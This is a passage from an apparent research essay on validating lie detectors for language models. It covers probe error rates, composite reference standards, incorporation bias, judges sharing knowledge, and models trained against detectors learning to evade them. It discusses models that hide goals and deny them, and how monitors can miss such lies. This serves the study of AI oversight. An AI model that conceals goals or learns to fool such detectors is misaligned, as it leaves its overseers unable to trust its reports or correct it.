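
Confidence that a model lacks a goal depends on the researchers' initial estimate as well as the probe's error rates, so a miss rate below 5% doesn't by itself give 95% confidence. Suppose a model denies having the goal, and a probe that misses 5% of lies and flags 10% of honest denials doesn't flag this one. If the researchers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was lying, that chance falls to 5.3%. If they initially thought it was 20%, it falls to 1.4%. The initial estimate is hard to justify for a hidden goal.

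Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is "well out of reach for current methods". Even on prompted lies, which are easier to detect than the lies of their trained organisms, their best detector that didn't read the reasoning trace had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model.

Correcting labels is a less ambitious use of a probe than proving that a model lacks a goal, but the probe has to be more reliable than the labels it corrects. Suppose a probe is wrong in 2% of cases, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the label is wrong in about 84% of the cases where the two disagree, so researchers could use the probe to correct the labels. If only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, the label is wrong in about 27% of disagreements, so using the probe to correct them would add more errors than it removed.

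### Combining signals into one standard

When no test is perfect, medical researchers can evaluate tests using latent class analysis or a *composite reference standard*, a fixed rule that combines several tests. For example, the rule might count a patient as having the disease if any of the tests is positive. Researchers then score a new test against the combined result. If the new test is itself part of the rule, it will look better than it is, a problem known as *incorporation bias*.

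The transcript judge, trace reader and probe from the earlier example each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers define a lie as any episode that all three signals flag, the probe catches 100% of lies by definition. If they define it as any episode that at least one signal flags, the probe never has a false positive. The rule also affects how common lies appear to be. If 20% of episodes are actually lies, the first rule counts about 10% of episodes as lies, and the second about 42%.

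To avoid incorporation bias, the researchers could leave the probe out and define a lie as an episode that both of the other signals flag. The probe then appears to catch 76% of lies, slightly below the true figure of 80%, because the other two signals sometimes both flag an honest episode. The trace-reading judge that Cooney and colleagues tested had something close to incorporation bias, because they had used the same traces to choose which lies to keep. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not use their probe to label the denials of hidden goals, so their results avoid this bias.

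Even without the probe, the remaining signals can still fail for the same reason. EleutherAI found an unexpected common cause in an experiment with 120 trivia questions. The model being tested, Gemma 3 27B, had answered 60 of them correctly in all five attempts and the other 60 incorrectly every time. EleutherAI paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know the answer. This reply counted as a lie for the questions the model had answered correctly and as honest for the rest.

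The replies were identical, but three judge models from different families distinguished lies from honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether one of the judges, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question itself predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what another model knows.

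These judges could therefore agree because of what they had all learned in training, without using any evidence from the reply. If fine-tuning had removed a fact from the suspect model, all three might mistake its honest reply for a lie. The judges did no better than chance when the suspect model denied knowing something about itself and there was no outside fact to check, so their success on trivia would be a bad reason to trust them on hidden goals.

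### After training against a signal

Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. If the detector flags a model less often after such training, the signal alone can't show which of these happened. The earlier validation can't show it either, because it measured the signal's accuracy on a model that hadn't been trained against the detector.

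Developers can put pressure on a signal without rewarding the model for a good score. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one that a probe flags least, they select for honesty but also for anything that makes the probe miss lies. They may also apply pressure by accident, as OpenAI did when some of its graders had access to reasoning traces.

As a precaution, researchers can reserve one signal for testing and keep it out of both training and model selection. This works best if the signal differs substantially from those used in training. Researchers also need to test the reserved signal on newly verified lies after each round of training, because training can change a model's activations even when nobody is trying to defeat a detector.

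### The case for promoting no signal

Given these conditions, one could argue that researchers should publish the verdicts from the transcript, the trace and the activations for every episode, and show where they disagree, rather than treat any signal as ground truth. If researchers choose one signal as ground truth, they count every disagreement with it as an error in another signal, and later readers can't recover what the rejected signals showed. Natarajan and colleagues offer some support for this view, advising organisations not to rely too heavily on any single detection method.

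Keeping the labels from each signal separate is good practice for anyone publishing a dataset. It takes little effort, and it lets other researchers rescore the detectors if a label turns out to be wrong. It is also the safest approach when a model denies having hidden goals, because there isn't yet enough evidence to justify trusting any one signal over the others.

But a monitor has to allow or block an action, and a developer has to release a model or hold it back, so both need a single verdict. If a report gives three conflicting verdicts and no rule for choosing between them, readers can pick the one they prefer. They would then be treating one signal as ground truth without stating their conditions for doing so. There is also little reason to withhold a single verdict on contextual falsehoods, because they can be checked against the transcript.

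It seems better to publish all the verdicts and treat one signal as ground truth only for a stated decision and kind of case. EleutherAI did something similar in its competition entry. Its probes had been unreliable outside their training data, so it used only one, and only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim it could check. The entry had an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for a version without access to the model's internals. The probe may not explain the improvement, because the entry also used the model's internal probabilities when the model judged its own replies.
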